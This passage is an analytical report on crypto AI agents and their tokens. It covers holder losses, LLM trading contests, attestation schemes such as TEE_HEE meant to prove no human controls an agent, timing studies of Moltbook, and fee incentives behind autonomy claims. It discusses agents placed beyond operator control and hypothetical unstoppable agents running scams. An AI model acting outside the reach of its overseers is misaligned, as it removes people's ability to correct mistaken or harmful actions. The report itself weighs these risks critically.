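| Aiccelerate DAO | 9,982 | −$165.8 million | −$29.69 | 6.2% |
| Seven others | 81,642 | −$53.9 million | $0.00 to −$21.05 | 4.3% to 27.5% |

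Of the 11 projects, Aiccelerate DAO had about 1% of the wallets but accounts for 87% of the net loss. One wallet in that project was down $56.7 million, almost 30% of the total for all 11.

It is hard to see how anyone could have lost that much by buying the token. Aiccelerate's market capitalisation peaked at $275 million, so a buyer would have had to buy more than a fifth of all the tokens at the peak price, or make a long series of terrible trades. The researchers don't identify the wallet, but it seems more likely to have belonged to the project, an exchange or a trading pool, and to have received tokens that the method counted as purchases. If so, the real net loss was much smaller than $191.7 million.

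About 62% of wallets lost money, 28% made money and the rest came out at exactly zero. Gains totaled about $2.2 billion and losses about $2.4 billion, so the net loss was small compared with either total.

The typical loss was tiny. The median ai16z wallet lost $3.93, probably because many people had bought only a few dollars' worth of tokens or received some for free. The researchers write that the median result was negative on every platform, but in their table it is zero for Lola and kotopia.

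The researchers also report that the top 1% of profitable wallets captured 81.4% of the gains, or $1.81 billion. These 2,590 wallets, about 0.3% of the total, made around $700,000 each on average. Yu and colleagues think that early insiders and large investors took most of the profits. The concentration of gains fits that explanation, but wallet data doesn't include owners' names, and some of the 2,590 may have belonged to exchanges or to outsiders who got lucky.

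They also compare the results to the payment pattern of Ponzi and pyramid schemes, where a few early participants profit from the many who join later. They stress that they aren't accusing anyone of running such a scheme, since these projects didn't necessarily promise fixed returns or set out to pay early buyers with later buyers' money.

The paper gives conflicting figures for holders' peak unrealized profits before the crash, with $2.4 billion in some places and $3.85 billion in another. It also gives $2.45 billion for ai16z alone, so the lower figure may leave out the other projects. Either way, holders couldn't all have collected these profits.

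The agents' tokens fell 93% on average from their highest prices, with individual falls ranging from 88% to 99%. SOL, Solana's own currency, fell 54% from its peak during the study. Someone who put $100 into the average agent token at its peak would have been left with about $7, compared with $46 for someone who bought SOL at its peak.

### Did the treasuries do better?

The 11 projects' treasuries were up $34.3 million while holders were losing money. The figures don't show that this gain came from successful trading by the agents.

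An agent's treasury and its token holders own different assets. The ai16z treasury held many tokens from other projects, such as degenai, while its holders owned ai16z. Truth Terminal's treasury lost money, but its token holders as a group made some.

The treasuries' gains also may not have come from trading. If a project gave ai16z tokens worth $10,000 and they rose to $50,000, the method would record a $40,000 profit, even if nobody had chosen to buy them. ai16z received many of its tokens as gifts, so this could explain a good part of its result.

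It is also unclear where the profits went. Yu and colleagues call them "paper gains" that the treasuries "retain", which suggests that the assets were still there. Yet ai16z, one of the treasuries with a large profit, held only $138,957 at the end of November 2025, down from a peak of almost $23 million. The team could have sold the tokens, spent them or moved them to another wallet. The method counts any token that leaves a treasury as sold at the day's price, so it can't distinguish between these possibilities.

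### Paying $118 for $1 of assets

At its peak, ai16z had a market capitalisation of $2.7 billion and a treasury that never exceeded $23 million, a ratio of about 118.

Other projects had much higher ratios. Aiccelerate's was about 1,600. Axelrod had $2,244 and a market value of $22.7 million, a ratio of about 10,100. Not every project was so overvalued. Two small ElizaOS projects, TOPKEK and kotopia, had ratios between 1 and 2.

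Yu and colleagues write that the ratio exceeded 10,000 for both Axelrod and Vader AI, but the peak values they list for Vader AI give a ratio of about 5,200. They may have meant the ratio on a particular day. For nearly all the agents, the treasury peaked after the token did, so Vader AI's treasury could have been worth half as much on the day its token peaked as it was later. They don't give a daily figure, so readers can't check this.

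They contrast these numbers with Aave, Uniswap and other established crypto services, whose ratios are below 1. That comparison makes the agents look even worse than it should, because the assets counted for those services are customers' deposits, which don't belong to the token holders. A bank's shares are also worth less than its customers' savings. They also make a fairer comparison with listed companies that hold cryptocurrency, which trade at one to three times the value of what they own.

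Some buyers may have been paying for something other than trading, such as the ElizaOS software or access to aixbt's data. In November 2025, aixbt's wallet held just $3,393, but it didn't need a large fund to provide data. The agents that people bought for their investing had very little money to invest, whether software or people made the decisions.

### Language models that did place trades

Suppose an agent had done everything its promoters claimed. Would it have made money? Several groups have since given language models money or market prices and let them trade. (A program can of course trade entirely by itself and do it badly.)

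The best-known test is Alpha Arena, the contest in Yu and colleagues' sample. In autumn 2025, a start-up called Nof1 gave six models $10,000 each to trade crypto for just over two weeks. Four lost money, and ChatGPT lost 63%, according to Protos' *LLM crypto trading contest finds LLMs can’t trade crypto*. ForkLog's *Four Out of Six AI Models Suffer Losses in Trading Tournament* reports that Alibaba's Qwen 3 Max moved into first place at the very end.

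Nof1 then ran four contests in US technology stocks with eight models. According to a Bloomberg report republished by ThinkAdvisor (2026), the models together lost about a third of the money, and only six of the 32 results were profitable. ForkLog's *AI Model Grok 4.2 Triumphs in Trading Tournament* quotes Nof1's founder, Jay Azhang, as saying that the winner, Grok 4.20, made money in all four contests and gained 12% on average. If he is right, the other seven models made a profit only twice in 28 attempts. A newer version of ChatGPT came second, after ChatGPT had finished last the first time.

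"LLMs can't really make money by themselves," Azhang told Bloomberg, adding that they need a sophisticated system around them. He has an interest in saying so, because his company's business is a system for building trading agents. But his contests support his first point.

Academic tests gave more mixed results. *AI-Trader* (Fan, Yang and colleagues, 2025) tested six models that searched for news and traded at current prices in three markets. In crypto, all six lost between 12% and 19% during two weeks in November 2025, while an index of major coins lost 14.3%. DeepSeek, which kept up to 41% of its money in cash, lost slightly less than the index. In US stocks, three of the six beat a Nasdaq-100 fund over about five weeks, but none beat the index in Chinese stocks.

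*StockBench* (Chen, Yao and colleagues, 2025) tested 13 models on past prices instead of in a live market. The prices came from March to June 2025, after the models' training data ended, so the models couldn't already know what would happen. In the table of results, eight of the 13 models earned more than a simple strategy of buying 20 stocks and keeping them. People often cite the study as showing that most models fail to beat this strategy, and its abstract gives that impression. The margins were small, with a best return of 2.5% against 0.4% for the simple strategy, and the test left out trading costs. In tests on other periods, every model did worse than the simple strategy in a falling market and better in a rising one.

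Rankings like these probably mean very little, judging by Wang (2026), *LLM Trading Agents Earn Beta, Not Alpha*. Wang ran six small and medium-sized models through past US stock prices 91 times. Two runs of the same model that differed only in their starting random number finished 5.2 percentage points apart on average. The gap between the best and worst models in 2026 was only 8.7 points, so a contest that runs each model once can easily reward the luckiest one.

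Wang also separated what each model earned by picking stocks from what it earned because the market, or a type of stock it favoured, had gone up. No run showed a statistically significant gain from picking stocks, but the models followed instructions well. When Wang added a rule to hold 30% in cash in uncertain markets, one model reduced its share in stocks in every test.

### Results from 2026

The models in these early tests are now old, but they were newer than those available when ai16z launched. Newer models haven't produced a clear change so far.

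In April 2026, ten models began trading currencies, precious metals and a stock index with $100,000 each. After six weeks, Qwen had gained 9.9%, the best result, and DeepSeek had lost 15.1%, the worst, according to HKU Business School's *Testing AI in the Real World* (2026). GPT-5.4 roughly broke even, while Claude Opus 4.6 made more than 1,000 trades and lost money. The models that did best on the school's reasoning tests were not necessarily the best traders. *LiveTradeBench* (2025) had found much the same in a 50-day test.

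One system did much better. *Inside the Trading Loop* (Jia, Yu and colleagues, 2026) reports that it returned 34.5% between March and August 2026, while a fund tracking large US companies returned 14.4%. But it traded in a practice account with no real money, and it had a bigger fall along the way. More importantly, the account ran on "deterministic fallbacks", fixed rules that took over from the language models, so it's hard to credit the models with the result.

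The largest record of models trading real money comes from Barton, Constantakis and colleagues (2026), in *What LLM Trading Agents Actually Do in Production*. They work for DXRG, which ran the system, and nobody independent has confirmed their account. For three weeks in February and March 2026, users put ether into 3,505 wallets, and a Qwen model traded 12 memecoins with it. About every five minutes, the model decided whether each wallet should buy, sell or wait. That came to hundreds of decisions a minute, far too many for a team of people to make by hand.

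This is close to what promoters had described in 2024, but most users lost money. Only 16.2% of the wallets made a profit, and the median wallet ended with about half of what its owner had put in. Together, users withdrew 92% of the ether they had deposited, so larger wallets presumably did better.

Each trade in the game cost 2.3%, so someone who bought and sold ten times would lose 37% of their money even if prices never moved. The organisers also regularly eliminated the weakest coin. The model's losses therefore can't show how it would have done in an ordinary market.

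A second DXRG system, which started in June 2026, had lower fees and mostly used practice money. In one week in August, 15% of its agents were in profit, compared with 53% of a sample of ordinary traders on the same exchange. The company took the sample from a leaderboard, which may have overstated how well ordinary traders did.

Using a more expensive model didn't seem to help. Barton and colleagues replayed 416 situations from the second system with three leading models and found no measurable difference in the quality of their decisions. Running Claude Fable 5 cost $203.61, compared with $8.25 for Qwen3.7-plus.

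How people set up their agents did make a difference. Users of both systems could write instructions and adjust sliders for things like risk and trade size. In the first system, 41% of the 87 people who used only the controls and never chatted with their agent made a profit, the best result of any group. In the second, the risk slider strongly affected how much agents borrowed to trade, but agents borrowed just as much in volatile markets as in calm ones.

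The developers also influenced the trades without choosing any of them. Agents in the second system saw a list of the three coins that had risen most. They bought the third-ranked coin 1.75 times as often as the fourth, which was just as attractive by the researchers' measures but wasn't on the list.

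## Can an outsider tell whether a person is in control?

DXRG's researchers could count their agents' decisions because their company ran the system. Someone who only follows an agent on X, or holds its token, has much less evidence. They may see payments from its wallet, the times of its posts, its code, a display of its reasoning, and whatever the operator has said about it. A few agents also have an attestation, a signed statement from the hardware about which program is running.

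### Payments, code, logs and promises

Wallet records are very hard to fake, but they show little about who is in control, because a payment looks the same whether the agent's program, its operator or a thief signed it. This is why Yu and colleagues could not confirm that any of the agents they studied traded on their own. *Giving AI Agents Access to Cryptocurrency and Smart Contracts Creates New Vectors* (Marino and Juels, 2025) describes the reverse problem, that investigators may not be able to tell that a harmful payment came from an agent, because an address could belong to anyone or anything.

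Wallet records are more useful for catching false claims. If Mara announces that Pip has never sold a token, one sale proves her wrong, whoever made it.

Published code shows what a program would do if someone ran it unchanged, but not whether anyone is running it. A reasoning log like Luna's is decent evidence that a model is generating plans, though the operator chooses what appears in it. An operator's own account is often the best evidence available, especially when it embarrasses the operator, as when rxbt admitted that an intruder had queued replies from a dashboard. But a promise not to interfere is almost impossible to check, and Nous Research points out that a developer who has seen a password cannot deliberately forget it.

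Changing the password isn't enough either. *TEE-enabled Social Games*, which describes an experiment with an X account from October 2024, explains that an app's owner normally keeps the access codes that let the app post for its users. The owner could use them again long after the users had forgotten about the app.

### The TEE_HEE experiment

On 29 October 2024, developers from Nous Research and from Teleport, a project of the blockchain company Flashbots, launched TEE_HEE to show that an agent could prove its independence. They called the difficulty of proving this the "mechanical turk problem", after an eighteenth-century chess machine with a person hidden inside. Their main example was Truth Terminal, because its operator could also post from the account. They accepted that he might be relaying the model's output faithfully, and did not claim to have caught him writing the posts.

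They solved this by giving the program passwords that they did not know. The program, running inside a trusted execution environment, took over an X account and its email address, changed both passwords, and removed other ways in, such as connected apps and open logins. It then posted every 30 minutes.

Outsiders could check this using the attestation, a statement signed by the processor. It contains a fingerprint of the software, a short code calculated from the software's files that changes if anyone alters them. TEE_HEE's statement also contained the name of its X account, and the program produced the statement immediately after changing the account's password. A sceptic could read the published code, calculate its fingerprint, compare it with the one in the statement, and confirm that the signature traced back to Intel, the processor's manufacturer. If everything matched and the hardware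 was sound, the program had taken control of the account and the program's makers did not have the password.

*Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (Allen, Anchuri and colleagues, 2026) describes the general guarantee as a certificate that an output came from running a particular program on a particular input. Such a system can also show that the program fetched its data from a particular website, but not that the data is correct. If Pip reads FROG's price from a site that Mara owns, an attestation could confirm that the price came from her site even if she made it up.

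The checking also took some expertise, so most followers would have had to trust someone who had it. TEE_HEE ran on software from Phala, whose *truth of AI Agent* sets out the steps. Outsiders could not yet rebuild the underlying system exactly from its source code, so they had to inspect the finished version for back doors. The settings file contained secrets, so the checkers relied on a cryptographic proof that it named the right program, which kept the rest of the file hidden.

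The first buyers of the TEE token were paying for provable autonomy before outsiders had what they needed to verify it. According to Phala, someone issued the token 34 minutes after the announcement, and the developers released all their code about two and a half hours after that. The token's valuation reached $45 million. Phala's timeline puts this at noon that day, which must be a mistake because the agent did not exist until the afternoon.

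Phala also claims that the attestation makes it easy to verify that the agent had no link to the token. That is partly right, because the code could show that the program had no means of issuing a token. But it couldn't show who owned the address that issued this one, or whether any of the developers had bought some. Nous Research stated that the experiment had no affiliation with any token. That may well be true, but outsiders again have only the operator's word for it.

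### What the attestation left open

Even a perfect attestation would have left several questions about TEE_HEE:

- **Who wrote the instructions?** People wrote the code. An agent with the instruction "praise FROG every morning" could pass the same checks as one without it, though anyone who read the instruction would know what to make of the praise.
- **Who supplied the model?** The language model did not run inside the sealed area. The program sent its requests to OpenRouter, a service that passes them on to models, and Nous Research acknowledged that it was trusting OpenRouter to handle them faithfully. If someone there had typed a reply by hand, the attestation would have looked the same.
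- **Who kept the machine running?** TEE_HEE's makers could still switch it off, and whoever pays for an agent's hosting can stop paying.
- **Who could change it?** After seven days, the program was to release the account's credentials to its makers, so that they could recover the account or hand it to another AI. From then on, followers would have had to trust them not to post. With an agent that accepts updates, outsiders would need to check every new version and find out who can approve one.
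- **Was the hardware sound?** Phala wrote that even hackers with physical access to the machine could not tamper with the agent. Researchers have since published attacks on this kind of hardware under the names WireTap, Battering RAM and TEE.fail. Flashbots reports that the TEE.fail researchers demonstrated theirs in a lab on a test copy of one of its systems, and maintains that its live products are safe. It has an interest in that conclusion. The attacks don't show that anyone tampered with TEE_HEE, but they do make the hardware's signature weaker evidence than Phala suggested.

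Nous Research was wrong to conclude that an AI without an attestation is "not an agent, it's just a sophisticated puppet", because a missing attestation doesn't show that a person is in control. If an operator never touches an agent after switching it on, the agent runs unattended even if the operator can't prove it.

There doesn't seem to be a public account of what happened to TEE_HEE after its first week, but the idea spread. Phala notes that Shaw Walters of ai16z reposted it the same evening, and Marino and Juels describe a later partnership between ElizaOS and the blockchain network Oasis that lets developers run ElizaOS agents on sealed hardware. At least one company was using Oasis to build agents for crypto finance. But Marino and Juels give no results, and a framework's support for sealed hardware doesn't show that a particular agent uses it. Nobody seems to have published an attestation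 covering the posts and wallet of ai16z's AI Marc, aixbt or Luna. aixbt can't have had TEE_HEE's level of isolation in March 2025, since anyone who got into its dashboard could queue a reply.

### Moltbook and the timing of posts

Without an attestation, researchers have to look for signs of human involvement in an agent's behaviour. The largest attempts looked at Moltbook, a discussion site modelled on Reddit that opened to AI agents in January 2026. Its posts about machine consciousness and a religion based on crustaceans made international news, and people soon asked who had written them.

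People could have written agents' posts on Moltbook. *When Agents Talk* (10a Labs, 2026) notes that a person could pass the site's test for agents by hand or with a language model's help, then publish through an agent's account. People also wrote the files that set each agent's personality and posting rules. The site's security was poor too. *The Moltbook Illusion* (Li, 2026) reports that an open database exposed the access codes of about 1.5 million agents, and that roughly 17,000 human accounts operated those agents.

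Li tried to separate the two kinds of activity by timing. Agents typically joined through OpenClaw, a program that wakes them at set intervals, so Li reasoned that an agent left alone would post at regular intervals and one prompted by a person would not. He measured regularity with the coefficient of variation, which is the standard deviation of the gaps between an account's posts divided by the average gap. If Pip's gaps are 3.5, 4, 4 and 4.5 hours, the coefficient is about 0.1. If Pip posts four times in twenty minutes and then not until the next day, the coefficient is well above 1.

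Only 9,838 of the 55,932 accounts had posted at least five times, the minimum for the test. Li classified those below 0.5 as autonomous and those above 1 as human-influenced:

| Coefficient of variation | Li's interpretation | Share of classified accounts |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | Autonomous | 15.3% |
| 0.5 to 1 | Unclear | 29.9% |
| Above 1 | Human-influenced | 54.8% |

These results do not measure how many accounts people controlled. Li had no set of accounts whose operators were known, so he could not calculate how often the method was wrong. He acknowledges this and relies instead on a shutdown in early February, after which every agent needed new access codes.

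He contradicts himself about which accounts returned first after the shutdown. In one place, he writes that human-influenced accounts did, and that they made up 87.7% of those posting in the first six hours. In another, he attributes a rise in regular posting over the next three days to automated agents, which he says needed no manual reconfiguration and resumed before their operators re-engaged. The figures themselves could both be right, because they cover different periods.

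The shutdown may also have distorted the classification. Suppose Pip posted every four hours for the fortnight of the study, except during the 44 hours when the site was down. It would have 72 gaps of four hours and one of 48, which gives a coefficient of about 1.1. Unless Li left out that gap, his method would have classified a regular bot as human-influenced.

*Form Without Function* (Zerhoudi, Ghosh Dastidar and colleagues, 2026) also shows that irregular timing alone is poor evidence of a person. It examined the 100 most active Moltbook accounts that were still posting near the end of its 40-day study. By its measure, 99 had irregular timing, yet the accounts looked plainly automated. One had performed 58,995 actions with a median gap of 0.012 seconds. Many programs work in bursts and then sit idle, which makes their timing irregular without any help from a person. The study counted comments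 as well as posts and used a lower threshold than Li, so its result doesn't show how many of his accounts he misclassified.

Li's best-known finding is that none of six viral themes, including the crustacean religion, started with a clearly autonomous account. He could classify the first poster by timing for only four. Since 15.3% of classified accounts counted as autonomous, four accounts picked at random would include no autonomous ones about half the time. Li also found that most of the themes became much less common after the shutdown. This fits his theory that people were promoting them, though interest in a news story usually fades anyway.

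### What speed and style can show

Speed is better evidence than regularity. *Autoreflection* (2026) describes an account called eudaemon_0 that published 6,224 comments in eleven days. Nearly half came less than five seconds after the previous one, and some comments of more than 500 characters arrived milliseconds apart, faster than anyone can type. Yet Moltbook briefly suspended the account for failing a test meant to confirm that it was an AI, so the test apparently rejected one of the accounts most likely to be automated.

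Software could still have been publishing what a person wanted. eudaemon_0 mostly discussed trust between agents, and its job was to build a security tool on that subject for its user. The timing is consistent both with the user telling it to promote the topic and with the model picking up the theme from its work.

A daily rhythm in activity is also ambiguous evidence of human control. *Agents in the Wild* (2026) found that activity on Moltbook rose and fell with the time of day and attributed this to the operators' time zones. People may have been prompting their agents while awake. But OpenClaw runs on the user's own machine, so some agents may have stopped because their users closed their laptops.

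*Social Simulacra in the Wild* (2026) tested text classifiers that sorted posts into Moltbook or Reddit, and they were right about 92% to 95% of the time. The researchers labelled everything on Moltbook as AI, including anything a person had typed there, so the error rate of 5% to 8% measures how well the classifiers recognised the site, not how well they detected people.

*Behind the Prompt* (Zerhoudi, Granitzer and colleagues, 2026) conjectures that no method based on public information can determine whether a person directed a particular post. Whatever an agent publishes by itself, its operator could have privately instructed it to publish, and the result would look the same. The paper allows one partial exception. If an agent responds to a surprising event faster than a person could write and send an instruction, it probably acted by itself, though a slow response doesn't prove anything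 either way. The paper adds that platforms could help by disclosing agents' instructions.

Their argument seems right for most posts, and it explains why Li's task was so hard. A longer record can make one explanation more likely than another, but an operator who schedules prompts every four hours will look just like a timer. *The Platform Is Mostly Not a Platform* (2026), which covers 61 days and more than 175,000 accounts, doesn't try to sort them into autonomous, human-directed and human-operated agents, because the platform doesn't verify which are which.

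Platforms could learn more than outsiders. In *Process Matters more than Output for Distinguishing Humans from Machines* (2026), people and AI agents did equally well on the picture puzzles that websites use to block bots, but they clicked the squares in different patterns. A site that records clicks could use this to spot a person logged in as an agent. A site could also use a timed test that only a machine can pass, as in *aCAPTCHA* (2026). This could keep out someone typing without a model's help, but not an operator who has a model take the test and then personally writes the posts.

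### Proof against safety

If Mara could prove that nobody, including her, was able to interfere with Pip, then nobody could correct Pip's mistakes either. Marino and Juels mention Lobstar Wilde, an OpenClaw agent that sent someone tokens worth $450,000 instead of a $100 tip. A bank can often reverse a mistaken transfer, but a blockchain payment is final. If a person had needed to approve anything above $1,000, they would probably have caught the mistake, but the agent would have had less claim to be in charge of its own money.

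Marino and Juels also imagine an agent that starts a pyramid scheme because someone told it to increase its crypto holdings. If it ran on a decentralised network under a pseudonym, the police might find no one to arrest and no machine to switch off. No agent in the 2024 boom came close to this, but people who work on the technology take the risk seriously. Allen and colleagues, a group that includes researchers affiliated with Flashbots and Teleport, list "unstoppable autonomous agents" among the dangers of combining AI with crypto. Juels helped write both papers, so they aren't independent warnings.

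TEE_HEE's makers kept an off switch and let themselves back into the account after a week. Both decisions made the agent safer but weakened its claim to independence. That compromise was sensible for an experiment, but a project selling a token would have more reason to leave out such controls or not mention them.

Proving what people can and can't do may be better than proving that they can do nothing. *TEE-enabled Social Games* describes an app that was meant to post a single message from each user's account, but X's permissions allowed it to do far more. The developers used sealed hardware to show that the app could not misuse the extra permissions. Mara could similarly publish a program that lets her stop Pip but not write its posts or choose its trades, and her followers could then check those limits.

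Mara would still have some influence, because she could switch Pip off for an hour if she saw that it was about to buy FROG and disagreed. A public record of every stop would at least let people see when she had done this. Stopping Pip wouldn't bring back money it had already sent, so a limit on large payments would protect the treasury better. But if Mara can change the limit whenever she likes, she can use it to block trades too.

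## Why did token markets reward claims of independence?

Teams could earn money without doing the work of proving that their agents were independent. Much of that money came from people trading an agent's token, so a claim that excited traders, such as that a chatbot ran itself, was valuable to the team whether or not it was true. It is harder to show that the claim raised prices, because these tokens could move 20% in a day for many reasons.

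### How the people behind an agent made money

On Virtuals, a creator could buy an agent's tokens before anyone else. According to the launch guide by Pear by Virtuals, 2,000 VIRTUAL, then about $3,000, bought 24.8% of the tokens. After that purchase, the token's market capitalisation was about $16,000. If it rose to $1 million, the creator's share would be worth $248,000 on paper. Launching the agent cost another 100 VIRTUAL, about $150.

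Virtuals also took 1% of every trade. It kept this fee while a token was on its bonding curve, according to Blockworks' *Virtuals*. Alea Research's *Spotlight* reports that a token "graduated" from the curve and could trade fully once it had collected 42,000 VIRTUAL. After that, Virtuals earmarked the fee for the agent's owner to cover maintenance of the agent.

At first, most of this money seems to have piled up. Jansen Teng of Virtuals said that developers could draw on it, but by mid-January 2025 nearly 13 million VIRTUAL had accumulated. Ismay (2025), in *What is the impact of large repurchases on Virtuals?*, values it at $48 million, and ChainCatcher's *Virtuals Protocol launches token buyback and burn plan* at about $40 million. Virtuals announced that it would use the money to buy and destroy agents' tokens. AIXBT's share was about $2.6 million. Destroying tokens makes the remaining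 ones scarcer, so a team that held its own agent's token would have benefited without receiving any cash.

On 15 January 2025, Virtuals announced a new split of the fee on graduated tokens, in a post quoted in CryptoCap's *Three reasons why VIRTUAL rallied over 30% today* (2025). Creators would get 30%, and 50% would go into a reserve for each agent, called the subDAO, until its use was decided. The remaining 20% would go to "affiliates", such as trading apps that brought in the trades.

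The rules changed again in March. *Virtuals Protocol Announces New Fee Distribution Model* (2025) reports that creators now got 70% of the fees, with 30% going to the Agent Commerce Protocol (ACP), a system through which agents buy services from one another. In April, Virtuals decided to give creators most of what the reserves had collected. Creators had to ask for it by 17 April, a week after the announcement, according to Bit2Me News' *Virtual protocol* (2025).

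| Trades | Where the 1% fee went | Team's fees on $10 million of trading |
|---|---|---|
| On the bonding curve | Virtuals | $0 |
| After graduation, before 15 January 2025 | Largely built up, then paid for buybacks | Probably little or nothing in cash |
| After graduation, 15 January to March 2025 | 30% creator, 20% affiliates, 50% reserve | $30,000, plus up to $40,000 from the reserve later |
| After graduation, from March 2025 | 70% creator, 30% ACP | $70,000 |

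Suppose Mara launches PIP on Virtuals, and after it graduates under the March rules, people trade $10 million of it in a month. The fee is $100,000, and Mara gets $70,000 of it, even if PIP's price halves during the month. Pip has sold nothing, and its treasury still holds $300. The $10 million needn't be new money, since $500,000 changing hands 20 times produces the same fee.

Mara then posts that Pip chose its latest purchase by itself, and the excitement leads to another $1 million of trading. She earns $7,000 from the post. She would have earned the same if she had chosen the purchase herself and lied about it.

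These rules didn't force anyone to lie, but teams earned money by getting people to trade, whatever the reason. Yu and colleagues make a similar point about the platforms, which earn fees on trading volume whether users win or lose.

The platform's income rose and fell with the excitement. DefiLlama, a site that tracks crypto projects' finances, puts fees on Virtuals at $14.8 million in December 2024, $16.6 million in January 2025 and $730,000 in March. The first two figures may be too low, because DefiLlama counts much of the fee on graduated tokens only when Virtuals pays it out.

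Agents earned much less from services. According to Coin Bureau, Virtuals' agents had completed 2.28 million jobs by October 2026 and earned $4.08 million, or about $1.79 per job. DefiLlama puts total fees since launch at about $75 million, roughly 18 times as much. The jobs figure comes from the platform, is unaudited, and probably leaves out services that agents sold elsewhere, such as aixbt's terminal.

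On Daos.fun, by contrast, creators earned money from a fund's profits. Solana Compass' *DAOs.fun* cites a report that creators and investors split profits equally, and says creators also took a one-time payment, the "creator carry", when a fund closed. If a fund grew from $1 million to $5 million, the creator's half of the profit would be $2 million. DEXTools' 2026 guide *What Is Daos.fun?* instead describes a management fee that each creator sets, so the terms may have changed.

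It is unclear what ai16z's founders collected under these rules, or whether Daos.fun would have counted as profit the tokens that other projects gave the fund. If it did, a creator could have earned a great deal from the publicity around an AI fund manager that never made a trade.

aixbt's team could also make money from its terminal, although people who bought AIXBT to get in paid whoever was selling the tokens, which might not have been the team. The team gained if it held AIXBT and the price rose, or if the purchase went through a pool where Virtuals collected its fee. Ismay notes that most AIXBT was available in pools that didn't use VIRTUAL, so it may have missed some fees.

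### Why say that nobody was in charge?

Crypto was already full of people promoting coins, so software that did it by itself was news. Its team could keep the story going by having it do something else for the first time, such as tipping a fan or hiring a painter. A token let people bet on the story. Even someone who thought people controlled Luna could buy LUNA if they expected others to believe it was independent.

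Independence also made an agent seem impartial. People who recommend tokens often own them or are paid to mention them, but a program has no savings to protect. aixbt's developers encouraged this idea by advertising that its posts were unsponsored. But they had their own token, and Truth Terminal's wallet held many coins that promoters had sent it. Readers who wanted unbiased advice needed to know what the operator owned and who paid them, whether or not a model wrote the posts.

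Claiming independence could also make a founder's reputation seem less important. Buyers who thought aixbt found tips by itself had less reason to worry that its developer was anonymous, and they might have expected it to keep running if he left. But somebody had to keep paying for the servers and models, so an agent with an unknown operator was a riskier purchase.

The game Spore.fun made agents' dependence on buyers unusually explicit. Chaffer and colleagues describe it as a "hunger games for AI agents" built on the Eliza framework. Once an agent's token reached a valuation of $500,000, the threshold at the time, the agent could produce two "children". If the valuation fell too low, the agent "died" and its remaining assets went to its parent.

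Chaffer and colleagues present this as a way for agents to evolve, and it may have changed them over several generations. But the agents that survived would be those whose tokens people wanted to buy, so an agent that made things up could have children while an honest one died because its posts bored people. People also influenced the next generation, because holders of the parent's token voted on its children's characteristics.

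### Attention rankings and constant posting

Traders could look up which agents people were talking about. Kaito, a crypto data company, and Cookie.fun, a website that tracked AI agents, ranked projects by "mindshare", an estimate of each one's share of the discussion on X. The rankings took some account of who was paying attention, so posting nonsense all day didn't guarantee a high ranking. But an agent that answered everyone at all hours had many more chances to start a conversation than a person did.

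The agent aixbt posted about 2,000 replies a day. If one in 50 got a response, that would produce 40 more posts a day mentioning aixbt, and it could answer all of those too. A high ranking might then lead traders to look at the token, and their posts about it could raise the ranking further.

Some of the discussion came from other bots. In December 2024, Chaffer and colleagues searched X for the title of their recent paper, "Incentivized Symbiosis", and found several agents discussing it, including Luna. They saw this as evidence that agents could spread ideas. But two of the bots asked about the "potential benefits" and "challenges" of "decentralized control and incentivized symbiosis in Web3 biometrics" in very similar words. These bots may just have been continuing whatever text their programs had sent to the models. A ranking that counted such replies in full would have measured how much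 the bots posted, even if no person was interested.

An agent could rank highly even if its developer told it what to promote and made it post every ten minutes. A high ranking therefore suggested that someone had kept the software running, but it was weak evidence that the model was deciding anything.

Virtuals later rewarded buyers' activity as well. In April 2025 it introduced Genesis, a launch system that replaced the bonding curve. According to Bankless, Genesis distributed 37.5% of a new agent's tokens based on points earned by contributing to the platform. More than 8,300 addresses had taken part by early May, according to DWF Labs. One person can have several addresses, so the number of people may have been lower.

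### Did the claim move prices?

The GOAT token fell in price after a typo by Truth Terminal made followers suspect that a human was writing its posts. This is the best evidence that buyers cared who was in control, but it covers only one token on one day, and many people sell in a falling market because others are selling.

The theft from aixbt is harder to interpret. AIXBT fell by more than 21% that day, which cut its market capitalisation by roughly $20 million, almost 200 times the amount stolen. Buyers must have been reacting to more than the missing ETH. They may have been worried about security, about a model that seemed to have given away $106,000, or about the dashboard that let someone queue replies, and the fall in price doesn't show which.

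ai16z's token rose despite public evidence against the claim. Its value was $37 million when Protos reported in October 2024 that people were running the fund, and about 70 times that at its peak in early January. Buyers may not have seen the correction, or they may have been paying for ElizaOS or for an AI trader they expected to arrive soon. Some of them probably just wanted to own something that was going up.

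Luna's wallet would be a useful test, but there doesn't seem to be a published study of how LUNA's price reacted to it. Luna reportedly began sending tips on 26 October 2024, but a price jump that day wouldn't be enough to show that the wallet caused it. The launchpad had opened that month, and Coinbase's Brian Armstrong welcomed the tipping campaign. Luna was also giving away tokens, which tends to attract people whoever is sending them.

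Another problem is that tokens on Virtuals, including LUNA, traded against VIRTUAL, so LUNA's dollar price could rise without anyone buying it. If one LUNA costs 0.01 VIRTUAL and VIRTUAL goes from $1 to $2, LUNA goes from 1 cent to 2 cents.

A fair test would start by measuring LUNA's price in VIRTUAL. Suppose LUNA rises 80% in dollars over three days while VIRTUAL rises 50%. Dividing 1.8 by 1.5 gives 1.2, so LUNA has risen 20% against VIRTUAL. The tokens of Iona and Olyn, the other members of Luna's band, would make a good comparison if neither had received a wallet by then. If they rose 15% against VIRTUAL, about 5 percentage points of LUNA's rise would remain to be explained. The test still couldn't separate the wallet's effect on that remainder from the effects of Armstrong's message and the free tokens.

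Agent tokens also made large gains when nothing had changed about the agents' independence. On the news of the buybacks in January 2025, AIXBT and several other agent tokens rose more than 20%, according to Ismay, and CryptoCap reports that VIRTUAL rose more than 30%. VIRTUAL also rose 32% around the time that Virtuals made it easier for developers to lock up their tokens and show buyers the schedule, according to The Defiant's *AI Agent Token VIRTUAL Surges 32% on Genesis Launch Updates*. The article also describes a wider boom in agent tokens, so that rise may have had little to do with the new feature.

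The wider boom explains much of the pattern in late 2024. Yu and colleagues list peak dates for ten agents' tokens, and seven fall between 26 December 2024 and 14 January 2025. VIRTUAL peaked on 1 January. If each token's price had depended mainly on its own team's claims about the agent, the peaks should have been more spread out. Yu and colleagues attribute the peaks to "shared narrative cycles", meaning that traders were excited about the same story at the same time.

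That doesn't rule out an effect from autonomy claims, because independent software was a large part of the story behind all the agent tokens. If traders saw Luna's wallet and concluded that agents in general were about to get rich, PIP might have risen too, even though Mara had announced nothing. A comparison between agents would miss this effect. Researchers would also need to compare agent tokens with other memecoins, which were booming for other reasons.

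The effect of celebrity attention is just as hard to separate out. ai16z took off while Marc Andreessen was posting about it, and Armstrong's message reached people who may never have heard of Luna. Famous people had more reason to mention a bot that seemed to act by itself, so the claim of independence may have worked partly by attracting them. But an ordinary memecoin's price can also jump when a celebrity mentions it.

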